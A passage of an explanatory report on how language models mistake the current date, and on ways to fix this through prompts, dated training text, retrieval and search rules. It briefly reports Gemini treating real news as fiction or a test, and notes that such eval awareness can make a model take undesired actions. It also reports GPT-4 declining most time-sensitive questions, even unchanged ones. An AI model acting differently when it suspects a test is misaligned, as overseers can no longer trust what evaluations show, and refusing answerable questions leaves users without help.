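The training data could explain both the wrong default year and the word "satire". If a model's data ends in early 2025, everything in it about 2026 is a plan, a forecast or a story, so a detailed report of an event in February 2026 looks most like fiction. But every model's data ends somewhere, and Kaufman, who uses several companies' models at work, describes this error as characteristic of Gemini. A longer gap between cutoff and use could make the error worse, and Gemini 3's gap was already about ten months at release. Something in the later training probably contributes too.

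A commenter on Kaufman's post guessed that the cause might be training against prompt injection, an attack that uses text in a web page or file to try to take control of a model. Such attacks often involve strange claims about the model's situation, so a model trained to resist them might also distrust strange but true claims. This explanation fits the suspicion of search results in Kaufman's examples better than it fits Karpathy's conversation, where the model accepted the search results at once. There is no direct evidence for it.

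The third possible cause is training on artificial tasks. Developers train and test models in constructed situations, some set in an invented future, and a model may learn that an unusual situation is probably a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that such suspicion rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards good results. The run shows that this kind of training can make a model much more likely to suspect a test, though it didn't involve Gemini and the talk's examples have nothing to do with dates.

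The test explanation has the most direct support, because Gemini's reasoning explicitly mentions tests. It also complements the first explanation, since the training text makes 2026 look like the future and the later training supplies a reason someone would pretend it is the present. Researchers could check this on an open model by giving the same real news to versions saved before and after reinforcement learning and counting how often each calls it fiction or a test.

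Suspicion of this kind could affect the model's actions as well as the wording of its reasoning. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* found that Gemini sometimes treats a contrived setting as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences, and that this can make it take undesired actions more often. It is an open question whether the same happens when the model mistakes the real present for a simulation.

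### Writing a date that works

A bare date in the system prompt leaves the model to work out why it doesn't match the training data. It is better to explain the difference. For a model with a June 2025 cutoff, the prompt might say:

*Today is 6 October 2026. Your training data ends in June 2025, about fifteen months ago. Prices, products and office-holders have changed since then, and you will see reports of events you don't know about. A later date is not a sign that a document is fictional or that this is a test.*

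Some parts of this wording have better evidence than others. The experiments with system prompts support stating the date, at least for getting a model to state the right year. The evidence for stating the cutoff is indirect. Restating a pretended cutoff helped models respect it, and Zhang and Choi's rule for lowering confidence requires the time between cutoff and question. The sentences about later events come from another reader of Kaufman's post, who suggested telling models during training that search results will one day surprise them, as news would surprise someone who had spent months in a cave. No published test compares the full wording with the date alone.

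The last sentence also carries a risk, because a model that accepts every dated document is easier to fool. The prompt should therefore rule out only the date as grounds for suspicion, not other signs of a fake.

The software should insert the current date with each request, because a date someone typed into the prompt months ago is worse than none. If the model's developer documents a standard line for the date, using that exact line is sensible, since the smaller OLMo 2 model was far more accurate after training with such a line.

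After asking "What year is it?", a tester should also ask a question that depends on the current date without mentioning it, such as how many months have passed since March 2024. With the prompt above, the correct answer is 31. For an open-weight model, the tester can repeat the verb test with the date in the prompt and see whether the model now continues "In 2025 there" with a past-tense verb. For a closed model, the tester can request many completions of the same sentence and count how many use each tense.

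The most useful test of whether a model rejects the date it is given mixes real news from after the training cutoff with invented news in the same style. The model does well if it accepts the real reports and still questions the implausible ones. The tester should run the test with search on and off, and read the reasoning where it is visible, because in Kaufman's examples the answers alone looked fine. Repeating every run without the date line shows whether the line made any difference.

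A few successful trials are weak evidence that a model will reliably accept the date it is given. If the model rejects the date in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing no rejections in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So even after a hundred trials without a rejection, the true rejection rate could be as high as about 3%, or 30,000 conversations a day on a service that handles a million.

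## Putting dates into training

A date in the prompt helps most if the model has already learned which facts belong to which dates. Ordinary pretraining teaches this poorly because most of the text has no date. Developers can add dates to the text, train on it in chronological order, or build a separate model for each period. They can also fine-tune an already pretrained model toward a chosen year.

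### A year in front of the text

Date conditioning in training means putting a date in front of each text. Dhingra and colleagues tried this with T5 in 2021. They split news articles from 2010 to 2018 into sentences, hid a name or a date in each one, and added a prefix such as "year: 2014". The model had to fill the gap, so training maximised

P(y | x, t; θ),

where y is the hidden text, x is the rest of the sentence and t is the year. For comparison, they used the undated model and the nine single-year models described earlier.

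Their test set, TempLAMA, has 50,310 fill-in questions about the years 2010 to 2020, taken from the fact database Wikidata. The right answer to "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" is Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The scores below are F1, here the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one, with a maximum of 100:

| Training | TempLAMA, 2010–18 | TempLAMA, 2019–20 | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 |
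|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, no prefix | 28.1 | 19.8 | 30.6 | 27.8 |
| One model per year | 28.5 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 26.7 |
| All years, with prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |

On TempLAMA, the date prefix added 1.5 points for years in the training data and 2.4 points for the two later years. This small gain shrank when the team trained on data from 2004 to 2018, which gave the model more facts to memorise. The yearly models did best on news from their own years but worst on later news, and together they had nine times as many weights as the model trained with the prefix.

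TempLAMA may understate how much a date can help. *Remember This Event That Year?* (2024) criticises it because 70.69% of its facts stay constant. That figure probably counts pairs of neighbouring years, since every question in the set has an answer that changes at some point. On average, a question has 3.3 different answers over 8.9 years, so its answer changes in about 2.3 of the 7.9 steps from one year to the next and stays the same in the other 71%.

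The prefix also made the model faster to update. Training the dated model on new articles took 30 times fewer steps than retraining from scratch to reach similar accuracy, and the model kept its older facts. Fine-tuning an undated model on new articles alone tends to erase the old facts, because nothing in the text shows which facts are old and which are new.

The larger studies from 2025 and 2026 described below sort text by date, but none measures the effect of adding a date prefix to ordinary web text. Li and colleagues had a suitable corpus in *TiC-LM* and listed timestamps as an idea for later work.

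### When a date helps

A date is useful only if the value depends on it. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, turn this into a formula. Let I be the identity of a fact, such as "the price of the van", Y the year and V the value. The benefit of knowing the year is the lowest possible training loss without it minus the lowest possible loss with it:

MI(V; Y | I) = H(V | I) − H(V | I, Y).

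H stands for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. MI stands for mutual information, meaning how much the year reveals about the value once the fact is known. Some invented cases:

| Text about one fact | Uncertainty without the year | With the year | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value changes once, halfway through | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
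| The value never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The value changes after 90% of the text, at New Year | 0.47 bits | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| The van has 50 different prices a year for two years | 6.64 bits | 5.64 bits | 1 bit |

In the third case, the average understates how much the year helps. The year saves 0.47 bits on average over all the text, but 3.3 bits on each statement of the new value, which users usually want.

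The last case shows why a year isn't enough for transient facts. Knowing the year only narrows 100 equally common prices down to 50, which is still too many for the model to predict the right one reliably. The full crawl date would remove nearly all the remaining uncertainty, if the model could memorise that many prices.

The benefit also depends on the order of the text, even though the formula gives the same result for any order over the whole corpus, because a model learns from one small batch at a time. If the text arrives chronologically and the van costs $41,200 throughout the current stretch, knowing the year doesn't help predict the price there, so training does little to teach the model to use the year.

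### Chronological or shuffled text

Zhao and Zhu tested this on invented biographies, which let them control every fact. The smallest version of their corpus has 25,000 people, each with 1,000 records spread across the years 2000 to 2024. Each record gives six attributes. Birthday and birth city never change, university and field of study change about three times, and employer and employer's city change about ten times. A typical record begins "In 2010, John Ivy Bi was born on December 17, 1979".

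They arranged the same records in six ways. Each person's records were either in chronological order or shuffled, and either all, half or none of them began with the year. They trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million weights on each version, going through the data five times.

A person's next record repeated the previous value 99.0% of the time in chronological text and about 20% of the time in shuffled text. In the stretches the team measured, knowing the year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in chronological text and 0.69 bits in shuffled text.

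A model trained on dated records in chronological order did well on questions about the years it had just seen but quickly forgot earlier ones, repeating this cycle on each pass through the data. One trained on the same records in shuffled order did well on every year. Zhao and Zhu call the first model a specialist and the second a generalist. Both process the year in a question, but the year affects the specialist's answer much less. A model therefore learns much less about time from dates added to chronological text than from dates added to shuffled text.

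The specialists had one advantage, which was that they learned new facts faster. To update a fact, the team trained a small set of additional weights on one sentence, such as "In 2020, John Ivy Bi worked at PepsiCo", until the new employer became more probable than the old one. The table shows the median number of steps for replacing a fact:

| Model size | No dates: chronological / shuffled | All dated: chronological / shuffled |
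|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 / 88 (42% fewer) | 53 / 73 (27% fewer) |
| 350 million | 50 / 116 (57% fewer) | 55 / 90 (39% fewer) |
| 682 million | 49 / 118 (58% fewer) | 54 / 87.5 (38% fewer) |

Adding facts about people the model had never seen gave savings in the same range. The table also shows that dates made the shuffled models easier to update. This is probably because a dated update has to change the answer for only one year, while an undated one competes with every earlier value.

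Zhao and Zhu explain the number of steps with an approximate law:

N ≈ D / (η · A · ‖g₀‖₁).

D is the initial gap between the log-probabilities of the old and new values, η is the learning rate, g₀ is the gradient at the first step (how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights), and A is a constant fitted once for all the models. Specialists update faster mainly because their gradients are larger. Predicted and measured step counts correlate at 0.91, but the law can be quite inaccurate for a particular pair. The smallest dated specialist had a gap 1.03 times as large as the generalist's and a gradient 2.02 times as large, which implies about half as many steps as the generalist, but it needed 73% as many.

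A developer can get most of both advantages by shuffling the older records and putting only the recent ones in date order. A 110-million-parameter model trained this way, with records from 2021 to 2024 in order at the end, was accurate about the past and the present. It needed 16% to 44% fewer update steps than a model trained on the same records fully shuffled, and its updates damaged fewer facts about other people.

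The team then gave Google's Gemma 2 9B a short additional stage of training on dated records, with the older ones shuffled and the recent ones in order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%, though most of that rise could have come simply from training on the answers. A fairer comparison is with a version trained on the same records in shuffled order, which needed 1.8 times as many steps per update.

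Unlike these biographies, real web text doesn't state each fact hundreds of times at regular intervals, and a page crawled in 2024 may repeat a fact from 2019. But the results of one larger study are consistent with this approach. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6 billion weights on Common Crawl snapshots, either in chronological order or shuffled, and tested them on more than 7,000 dated questions. The ordered models matched the shuffled ones on general language tests and gave more up-to-date, precise answers to questions that depend on time. The shuffled models did better on older facts.

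### Training on one month after another

Ordered training also suits a developer who wants to keep updating a model instead of retraining it from scratch. Text changes enough to require such updates. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that three widely used web corpora shift steadily in topics and wording, and that a model's performance drops more when it is trained on past text and tested on future text than the reverse.

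*TiC-LM* is the most thorough test of monthly updating. Li and colleagues prepared 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots from May 2013 to July 2024, with 2.9 trillion tokens for training. In their longer runs, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, then on about 2.9 billion from each later month.

The main risk of updating a model on new text is that it forgets what it learned from older text. The main remedy is replay, which mixes older text into each update. In month t, if new text makes up a share α of the update, each of the t − 1 earlier months gets a share of (1 − α)/(t − 1). The team tried α = 1/2, which makes half of every update new, and α = 1/t, which gives every month so far an equal share. With α = 1/t, new text makes up less than 1% of the update by the last month.

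Each score below is a log-perplexity minus that of a model trained on all the months together. Lower is better, and a score of 0.082 means a perplexity about 8.5% higher than that model's.

| Method | Training tokens | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Half new, half replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 |
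| Retraining from scratch about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Half replay did nearly as well as retraining for older months and better for the current month, with 2.6 times less compute. The runs in both replay rows also used a learning rate with a lower peak each month. That change alone reduced the score on older months only from 0.082 to 0.058, so most of the improvement came from replay.

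The best share of old text depends on the subject. For documentation of NumPy, a programming library from 1995, half replay improved the score for the current version from 0.070 to 0.038. For PyTorch, which came out in 2016, half replay worsened the score from −0.002 to 0.032, and equal shares worsened it to 0.119, because snapshots from before 2016 contain nothing about PyTorch. Price pages are probably more like PyTorch, since replaying them without dates would reintroduce old prices while the model was learning new ones.

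All these tests measure perplexity. The team also tried scoring answers as right or wrong, but couldn't distinguish the differences between methods from noise, so it's unclear how many more questions about current facts a monthly model would answer correctly. In the Wikipedia tests, the model often did best on a given month's facts years after training on that month's snapshot, presumably because the crawl picked up the changed articles late.

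### Separate experts for separate periods

A developer can also keep the periods apart inside the model. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, divided 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu by crawl date into six two-year periods from 2013 to 2024. They trained a small model, or expert, with 480 million weights on each. For a question with a date, the software excludes the experts from later periods and combines the others' predictions:

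P(next token) = Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(next token).

The weights wₖ add up to 1. They can be equal, or a small network called a router can set them for each input. In the best version, the team also continued training the experts together.

They tested the system on 10,063 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options included answers from the past and the future. The two versions with a trained router scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with around 3 billion weights, which received the date in the prompt. The system's six experts have 2.9 billion weights in total, so it is similar in size to those models, although the team stresses how small each expert is. The best version also chose answers from the future up to 15% less often.

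Splitting the text lowered the average score on eight general tests from 52.5%, for a single model trained on all the text, to 49.6%, for the best split version. No expert was trained on more than a quarter of the corpus, and the two newest years supplied only 9.8 billion tokens.

The main advantage is that the system is easy to update. A new period needs only one new expert, and the old experts stay fixed, so they can't lose what they learned. But each period lasts two years, and a price can change a lot in that time. It is also unclear how strictly the cutoff applies within a period. According to the paper's summary, the system excludes any expert whose period ends after the date of the question, but according to the description of the method, it includes the expert whose period contains that date. Under the second rule, the answer to a question from January 2023 could draw on text from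 December 2024.

### Models that end at a chosen date

The strictest way to keep a model from knowing about later events is to train it only on text from before a given date. Economists want such models for testing forecasts on past data. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't fully work, as the earlier experiments on pretended cutoffs showed.

ChronoGPT is a series of language models, one for each year-end from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned these models to act as assistants. Fine-tuning can also introduce facts from after a model's cutoff date, so they screened the example conversations with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it classified with full confidence as containing nothing from after 1999. More than 425,000 conversations remained.

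They then asked every model to complete sentences about presidents and major events. For events up to their cutoff, the models were right in 67 of 83 cases about presidents and 76 of 80 about major events. The models were never right about later events. This is good evidence against widespread leakage, though a dozen famous items can't rule out smaller leaks. The models are weak assistants. An automatic judge preferred their answers only 13% to 17% of the time over those of Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat, which had trained on about 31 times as much text.

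In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-weight models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Training each model took about 2,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor. To keep later knowledge out of the fine-tuning, they built about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's pages. A program rejected any pair containing a word that was neither in the source page nor on a short list of connecting words.

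Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained one model with 4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of FineWeb in chronological order and saved a copy after each year's data. This took less compute than training a separate model for each year, but the early copies were trained on much less text.

They say the performance lost by excluding later text is "very little", but their results only partly support this. The 2024 version scored 72.2% on HellaSwag, close to the 76.0% of Google's Gemma 3 4B. But it scored 54.4% on an easy science test, against Gemma's 81.8%, and averaged 58.1% over seven tests, against Gemma's 69.2%. Those differences can't all come from the date limit, since the models also differ in training data and design.

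Historians use the same approach with much earlier dates. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Ranke-4B, which has training data cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1913.

A date-limited model is no better at giving the van's current price than any other model with the same cutoff. It still mixes old and new facts from before that cutoff. For instance, some ChronoGPT models with cutoffs between 2015 and 2024 named George W. Bush as the president elected in 2008.

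### Turning a finished model toward a year

All of this requires control over pretraining. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao and colleagues asked whether a pretrained model can learn to use the newest facts it already has.

The researchers first built a question set, TAQA, from Wikipedia tables with a column for the year. GPT-4 wrote the questions and a program took the answers from the tables. The set contains 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. In a sample of 200, they judged 185 correct. They used 10,148 questions for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for testing, and no Wikipedia page supplied questions to more than one group.

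The team tried three ways of moving Llama 2 from 2019, the year its answers matched best, to 2022, the last year in its training data:

- **Prompting.** They added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question and put five example questions with 2022 answers in front of it.
- **Fine-tuning to a year.** They sampled ten answers from the model for each training question, chose the 5,000 questions where it came closest to the right 2022 answer, and trained it on those. The questions contained no date, so the model had to change its default.
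- **Adaptive fine-tuning.** For each question, they searched backward from 2022 for the latest year whose answer the model could produce. They then trained it to name that year before giving the answer.

The table shows F1 scores for the 70-billion-parameter version. "Any year" gives full credit for an answer that was right at any time from 2000 to 2023.

| Method | Against 2022 answers | Against any year's answers |
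|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompting | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuning to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The increase from 17.2 to 27.9 is the 62% gain the paper reports. Prompting achieved nearly all of that gain without changing the model. Adaptive fine-tuning scored slightly lower on 2022 but had the best any-year score, as expected, since it lets the model fall back on an older fact.

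The evidence suggests that fine-tuning did not work by teaching the model new facts or simply the format of the test. The model improved no more on questions similar to the training questions than on others, and training on answers from random years didn't move it toward the present. Training on Natural Questions, an older question set, moved it toward 2017. Fine-tuning could also move the model to an earlier year, and fine-tuning it to 2010 multiplied its score for that year by 2.8.

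So Llama 2 had learned many newer facts that it didn't give by default. But this explains only part of its low score for 2022, which was 38.7 points below its any-year score before fine-tuning and still 27.5 points below afterward. Some of the gap exists because it's easier to match one of many answers than a single one. The model had also seen no text from the last months of 2022, and probably little about the months before.

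Newer models still give outdated facts even when they know the current ones. In Phan and Nguyen's test on Vietnam's provinces, described earlier, assistants from 2026 that knew about the reform often left it out of their answers until the question mentioned a date. Nobody has run the full *Set the Clock* procedure on those assistants, so it isn't known how much fine-tuning would help them.

Some evidence from inside smaller models suggests why a date in the question has this effect. In *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall*, Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2026) looked for internal features that respond to years in Gemma 2 2B. They found 31 that responded to every year they tested. Suppressing these features shifted the model from the answer it gave for a stated year toward the one it gave when asked for the most recent case. Suppressing 31 random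 features hardly shifted it. The year features seem to help the model select among stored answers, so without a date it may lack the signal to select the newer one.

### When the dates are wrong

Random errors in the dates weaken date conditioning but don't necessarily ruin it. Suppose a fact changes once, halfway through the text, and 10% of the statements about it carry a year from the wrong half. The year then gives 0.53 bits of information about the fact's value instead of 1, but the right value is still the most probable one, at 90%.

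Real date errors are worse because they tend to go in one direction, since a crawl date can be years later than the text. If a 2024 snapshot contains 40 old copies of an address and 10 corrected ones, a model that learns from crawl years will give the old address a probability of 0.8 for 2024. Chronological training has the same problem, perhaps more severely, because it puts those 40 copies near the end of training, where they have the most influence.

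For separate experts and date-limited models, the dangerous error is a date that is too early, because the model then trains on information from after the period it is meant to cover. The electric van's page has a publication date of 2021 but a price from March 2024. Sorting by publication date would put that price in the 2021 language model's training data, which sorting by crawl date would avoid. Printed pages that were scanned and dated wrongly are another source of early dates, according to He and colleagues.

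Crawl dates are the right choice for keeping later facts out of the training data. FineWeb's dates are crawl dates, though Kelly and colleagues describe them as publication dates. Using crawl dates doesn't weaken the guarantee against leakage, but it means the 2013 version may have learned mostly from older pages.

Fine-tuning toward a year depends on far fewer dates, so people can check them. If the answers come from the wrong year, the model will learn to prefer that year. Zhao and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to establish exactly when a fact changed.

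### Choosing a method

For a new model, the evidence favors putting dates in the text, shuffling the older material and training on the most recent material last. The date line should include the day for prices and rankings and make clear what the date refers to, as in "Page saved on 14 March 2024" or "Article published on 6 September 2021". Some text should stay undated, because users will ask undated questions. In Zhao and Zhu's experiment, training in chronological order still led to faster updates when only half the records had dates. This combination has worked on invented biographies, so a developer should try it on a small model trained on real web text before paying for a full run.

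For a yearly refresh, a good default is to continue training the existing model on half new and half old text. The share of new text should be higher for subjects that change quickly, and a trial on held-out pages from each subject can determine how much higher. If the original training text had dates, both the new and old text should have them too. Separate experts make sense mainly when the old versions must remain unchanged.

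For a finished model, the best first step is to put a date in the prompt, which takes almost no effort and is often the only option for a closed model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand questions is worthwhile when the operator can't control the prompt or doesn't want to send examples with every request. The adaptive version is safer if the model's knowledge of its last year is patchy. None of these methods can supply a price from after the training data ends.

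## Looking facts up and judging whether they are still current

A model asked for the electric van's price in October 2026 must therefore look it up. It has to decide whether to search, what to search for and which results to rely on. A mistake in any of these decisions can lead it to give the old price.

### Predicting how long a fact lasts

Searching for every fact would be wasteful, since many of the facts a model learned in training don't change between its cutoff and the question. Zhang and Choi therefore trained models to predict how long a fact will stay true from its wording. For example, the correct prediction for "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" is four years.

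They took some of their training examples from TimeQA, a question set built on Wikidata, which records when one answer replaced another. The rest came from CNN and Daily Mail passages that state a duration, such as a goalkeeper's 12-month contract. They added the word "lasting" and two blanks to each statement, then trained a network based on BERT, a Google language model from 2018, to predict the missing duration.

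On facts from real search queries, the trained models came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. The Wikidata examples were far more useful than the news passages. Most facts in this test last between months and decades, so the results are little evidence of how well the models would handle a price that changes weekly.

Zhang and Choi then used the predictions to correct a system's confidence. If c is the original confidence, d the fact's duration and m the time since training, the corrected confidence is

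c × P(d ≥ m).

The test used systems from 2018 that had to answer questions as of 2021. The table gives the calibration error, the average difference between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A lower error is better.

| Correction | T5, answering from memory | DPR, looking up a 2018 Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| The same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
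| Reduction by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero confidence in every answer that had changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The predictions reduced the error by 51% for T5 and 46% for DPR. But most of that reduction came from lowering confidence for all answers, especially for DPR, where telling short-lived facts from lasting ones added only a little.

A cruder way to avoid outdated answers is to decline every question whose answer might have changed. GPT-4 declined 86% of these questions, including 79% of those whose answers had not changed.

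### When a search is worth its cost

A simple model of change is enough to work out a rule. Suppose a fact lasts d on average and is equally likely to change in any week. The probability that it hasn't changed after a time t is then

P(still true) = e^(−t/d).

For a model that somebody uses 39 weeks after its cutoff, this gives:

| Fact | Average duration | Probability that it is still true |
|---|---|---|
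| Who holds an office | 4 years (208 weeks) | e^(−39/208) = 0.83 |
| A song's chart position | 3 weeks | e^(−13), about two in a million |

A constant rate is only an approximation. Elections happen on known dates, so the probability that an office-holder is still in office is much lower than 0.83 if the 39 weeks include an election, and higher if they don't. Also, t should be measured from the effective cutoff. If the model learned who held the office from text that was already two years old at the reported cutoff, t is 143 weeks and the probability falls to 0.50.

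Let p be the probability that the fact has changed, L the cost of a wrong answer and C the cost of a search. Answering from memory then costs pL on average. If searching always produces the right answer, it costs C, so the model should search when

pL > C.

Searches sometimes fail. If the answer is still wrong with probability q after a search, the expected loss from searching is C + qL, and the condition for searching becomes (p − q)L > C. A search that is less reliable than the model's memory is therefore never worth making, however small C is.

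*Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports costs for 144 difficult questions, which can be used to get a realistic value for C. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's tokens cost $5.70 without search and $11.80 with it, so searching added about 4 cents a question, before any fees for the searches themselves. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it added about 46 cents a question.

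If a check costs 4 cents, checking the office-holder is worthwhile when a wrong answer would cost more than about 25 cents. If the check costs 46 cents, that threshold rises to about $2.70. For the chart position, p is practically 1, so a search is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than the search. Looking up a single price should be cheaper than answering these questions, because many of them need several searches.

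Zhang and Choi tried a simpler rule, which was to search an updated Wikipedia only when a fact was at least 50% likely to have changed. Their system searched for 45.7% of the 322 questions and answered 20.5% of all the questions correctly, compared with 19.6% when it always searched. The difference is only about three answers, so the rule avoided about half the searches without reducing accuracy. But a 50% threshold makes sense only if a wrong answer is twice as bad as having to search. For most users it is much worse than that, so the threshold should be lower.

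### Facts that nobody asks about

A model can apply the rule to a fact only if it notices that its answer depends on that fact. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a five-day itinerary in Normandy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with search on, included the Bayeux Tapestry Museum, which is closed until October 2027. When asked directly whether the museum would be open, the model found that it was closed.

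Researchers built a test from deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the tested models' reported cutoffs. For each event, they wrote two prompts. One asks about it directly, such as "Is Tony Hoare, the British computer scientist, alive?" The other makes a request for which the person used to be an obvious suggestion, such as finding veteran British computer scientists to write a foreword. They kept a request only if the model, with search off, recommended the person all three times it was asked. If the same model leaves the person out with search on, it probably found the change by searching.

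These are the percentages of correct responses about deaths when four of the eight models used their own company's search tool:

| Model | Low effort: direct question / request | High effort: direct question / request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 / 57.5 | 100 / 92.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5 / 54.0 | 100 / 87.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0 / 58.5 | 96.5 / 69.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.0 / 58.5 | 98.5 / 64.5 |

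For departures from office, the median gap between the two kinds of prompt was smaller, at 18.7 points with low effort and 15.0 with high effort.

To find the cause, the team also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 setups, at least three-quarters of the failures involving deaths happened because the model never ran a search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't search at all for 23% of these requests, even at high effort. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models. Higher effort helped mainly by making models search. It reduced this kind of failure by 28.9 points on average, and accuracy rose by 28.1.

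In these runs, the system prompt included the date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering anything that might depend on time. Such a prompt is still sensible, but it doesn't make a model check everything it should.

Models are more likely to check whether someone still holds an office than whether someone has died, probably because office-holders change routinely. Phukan and colleagues point out that how often a fact changes isn't enough to decide whether to check it, because a death is rare but rules out every invitation to that person. The search rule handles this correctly. If there is a 2% chance that a proposed speaker has died since the cutoff, and inviting a dead person would do $50 of damage, the expected cost of not checking is $1, far more than a typical search costs.

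Telling the model to verify every fact behind its answer might help, though the team didn't test it. It would also require many checks. An itinerary with 20 stops would need 60 just to confirm that each stop exists, is open and can be reached, and any replacement for a failed stop would need checking too. More recent training data could make the checks better targeted, since a model trained on news of an upcoming election would have a cue to look up who won.

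### The year in the query

A model that assumes the year is 2025 may turn "What does the van cost?" into a search for "electric van price 2025". The search engine then ranks pages that mention 2025 higher, so the results seem to confirm the assumption. The user never mentioned a year and usually doesn't see the query.

Hu and colleagues list a wrong time in the query as a typical way for a search to fail. They don't count these cases separately, but they report how often a search missed necessary evidence, because of either a bad query or the search engine. Such misses contributed to 27.8% of the failures they reviewed for GPT-5.4 and 23.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and wrong years can explain only some of them. Both are strong models run at high effort. A small model that hasn't been told the date would probably put the wrong year in a query more often.

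A search query can mislead a model even without containing a year. Some models in the *BlindToChange* test searched for a person's recent appearances or official acts. Shortly after a death or resignation, most pages about these activities still date from before it, so the results make it look as if nothing has changed. Asking about the change directly, as in "Is she still mayor?", is much safer.

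The prompts in both studies contain instructions that could help. Phukan and colleagues state the date, while Hu and colleagues, for one of their question sets, give a year and tell the model to interpret "current", "latest" and "this year" as referring to it. Neither study measures what the instruction contributes, and neither instruction mentions the wording of queries. A developer could add:

*Take any year in a search query from today's date or from the user's question. For a current price, leave the year out and check the date of each result.*

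The search software could enforce this by flagging any query that contains a past year the user didn't mention.

### Why an old page can rank first

Many retrieval systems represent the query and each document as lists of numbers and rank the documents by how similar their numbers are to the query's. These systems are trained to match meaning, so they tend to return documents on the right subject but from the wrong period, as *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* explains.

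Aggregator pages are especially likely to cause this. The March 2024 copy of the van page contains the text "Price today: $41,200", which almost perfectly matches the query "van price today" and will do so as long as the copy is in the index. A newer article reporting that dealers have cut the price may match the query less well.

Showing the model a date with each result helps only if the date is right, and the audit of date-filtered search showed how often a page's text is newer than its listed date. If the live van page is listed under September 2021, a model might reject the correct price as five years old. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) has a second language model judge each result by its text and ignore the listed date. This check is meant to remove information that is too new, but it could also find text that is too old if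 the text contains some clue to its age, which a bare price table often lacks.

A model can give an outdated answer even after opening the page itself. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested AI search services on pages that changed between two questions. For about 60% of the follow-up questions, OpenAI's service quoted the old version even though it had fetched the new one while answering. Anthropic's service never did this, and xAI's did it for 2% of the follow-ups in one of the two tests.

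According to the paper, OpenAI's tool probably reads a stored copy of the page, and the new fetch only refreshes that copy for later use. The outdated answers used about a third fewer input tokens than the updated ones, as if the model had read no new page. So a shopper who asks about the van again after a price cut could get the old price with a link to a page that shows the new one. This error would not show up in a log of the service's page fetches, so the tool would have to pass on when it made the copy.

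### Retrievers that prefer a period

A retriever can also learn to favour documents from one period. The method in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* trains on a text together with two related documents, one from the preferred year and one from another year. It minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary matching loss and

−log σ(β[(S₁ − S₂) − (R₁ − R₂)]).

S₁ is the similarity between the text and the document from the preferred year, and S₂ is the text's similarity to the other document. R₁ and R₂ are the same similarities computed with a slowly updated copy of the retriever. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. The loss falls when the retriever scores the preferred year's document higher, relative to the other document, than its copy does.

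The table shows results for Contriever, a widely used retriever, on dated questions. The score is higher when the right documents are near the top of the first five results, with a maximum of 100.

| Retriever | Questions about 2018 | Questions about 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| No preferred year | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Trained to prefer 2018 | 38.7 | 11.6 |
| Trained to prefer 2021 | 23.2 | 42.9 |

Each trained version gained more than seven points in its own year and lost at least as much in the other. That suits an assistant that only answers questions about the present, but not an archive. For the years in between, the team mixed the two versions' weight changes, which gave usable retrievers for 2019 and 2020 without further training.

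A preferred year is still too coarse for weekly prices, so for those it is better to store each page's crawl date and sort by it.

### When a document contradicts memory

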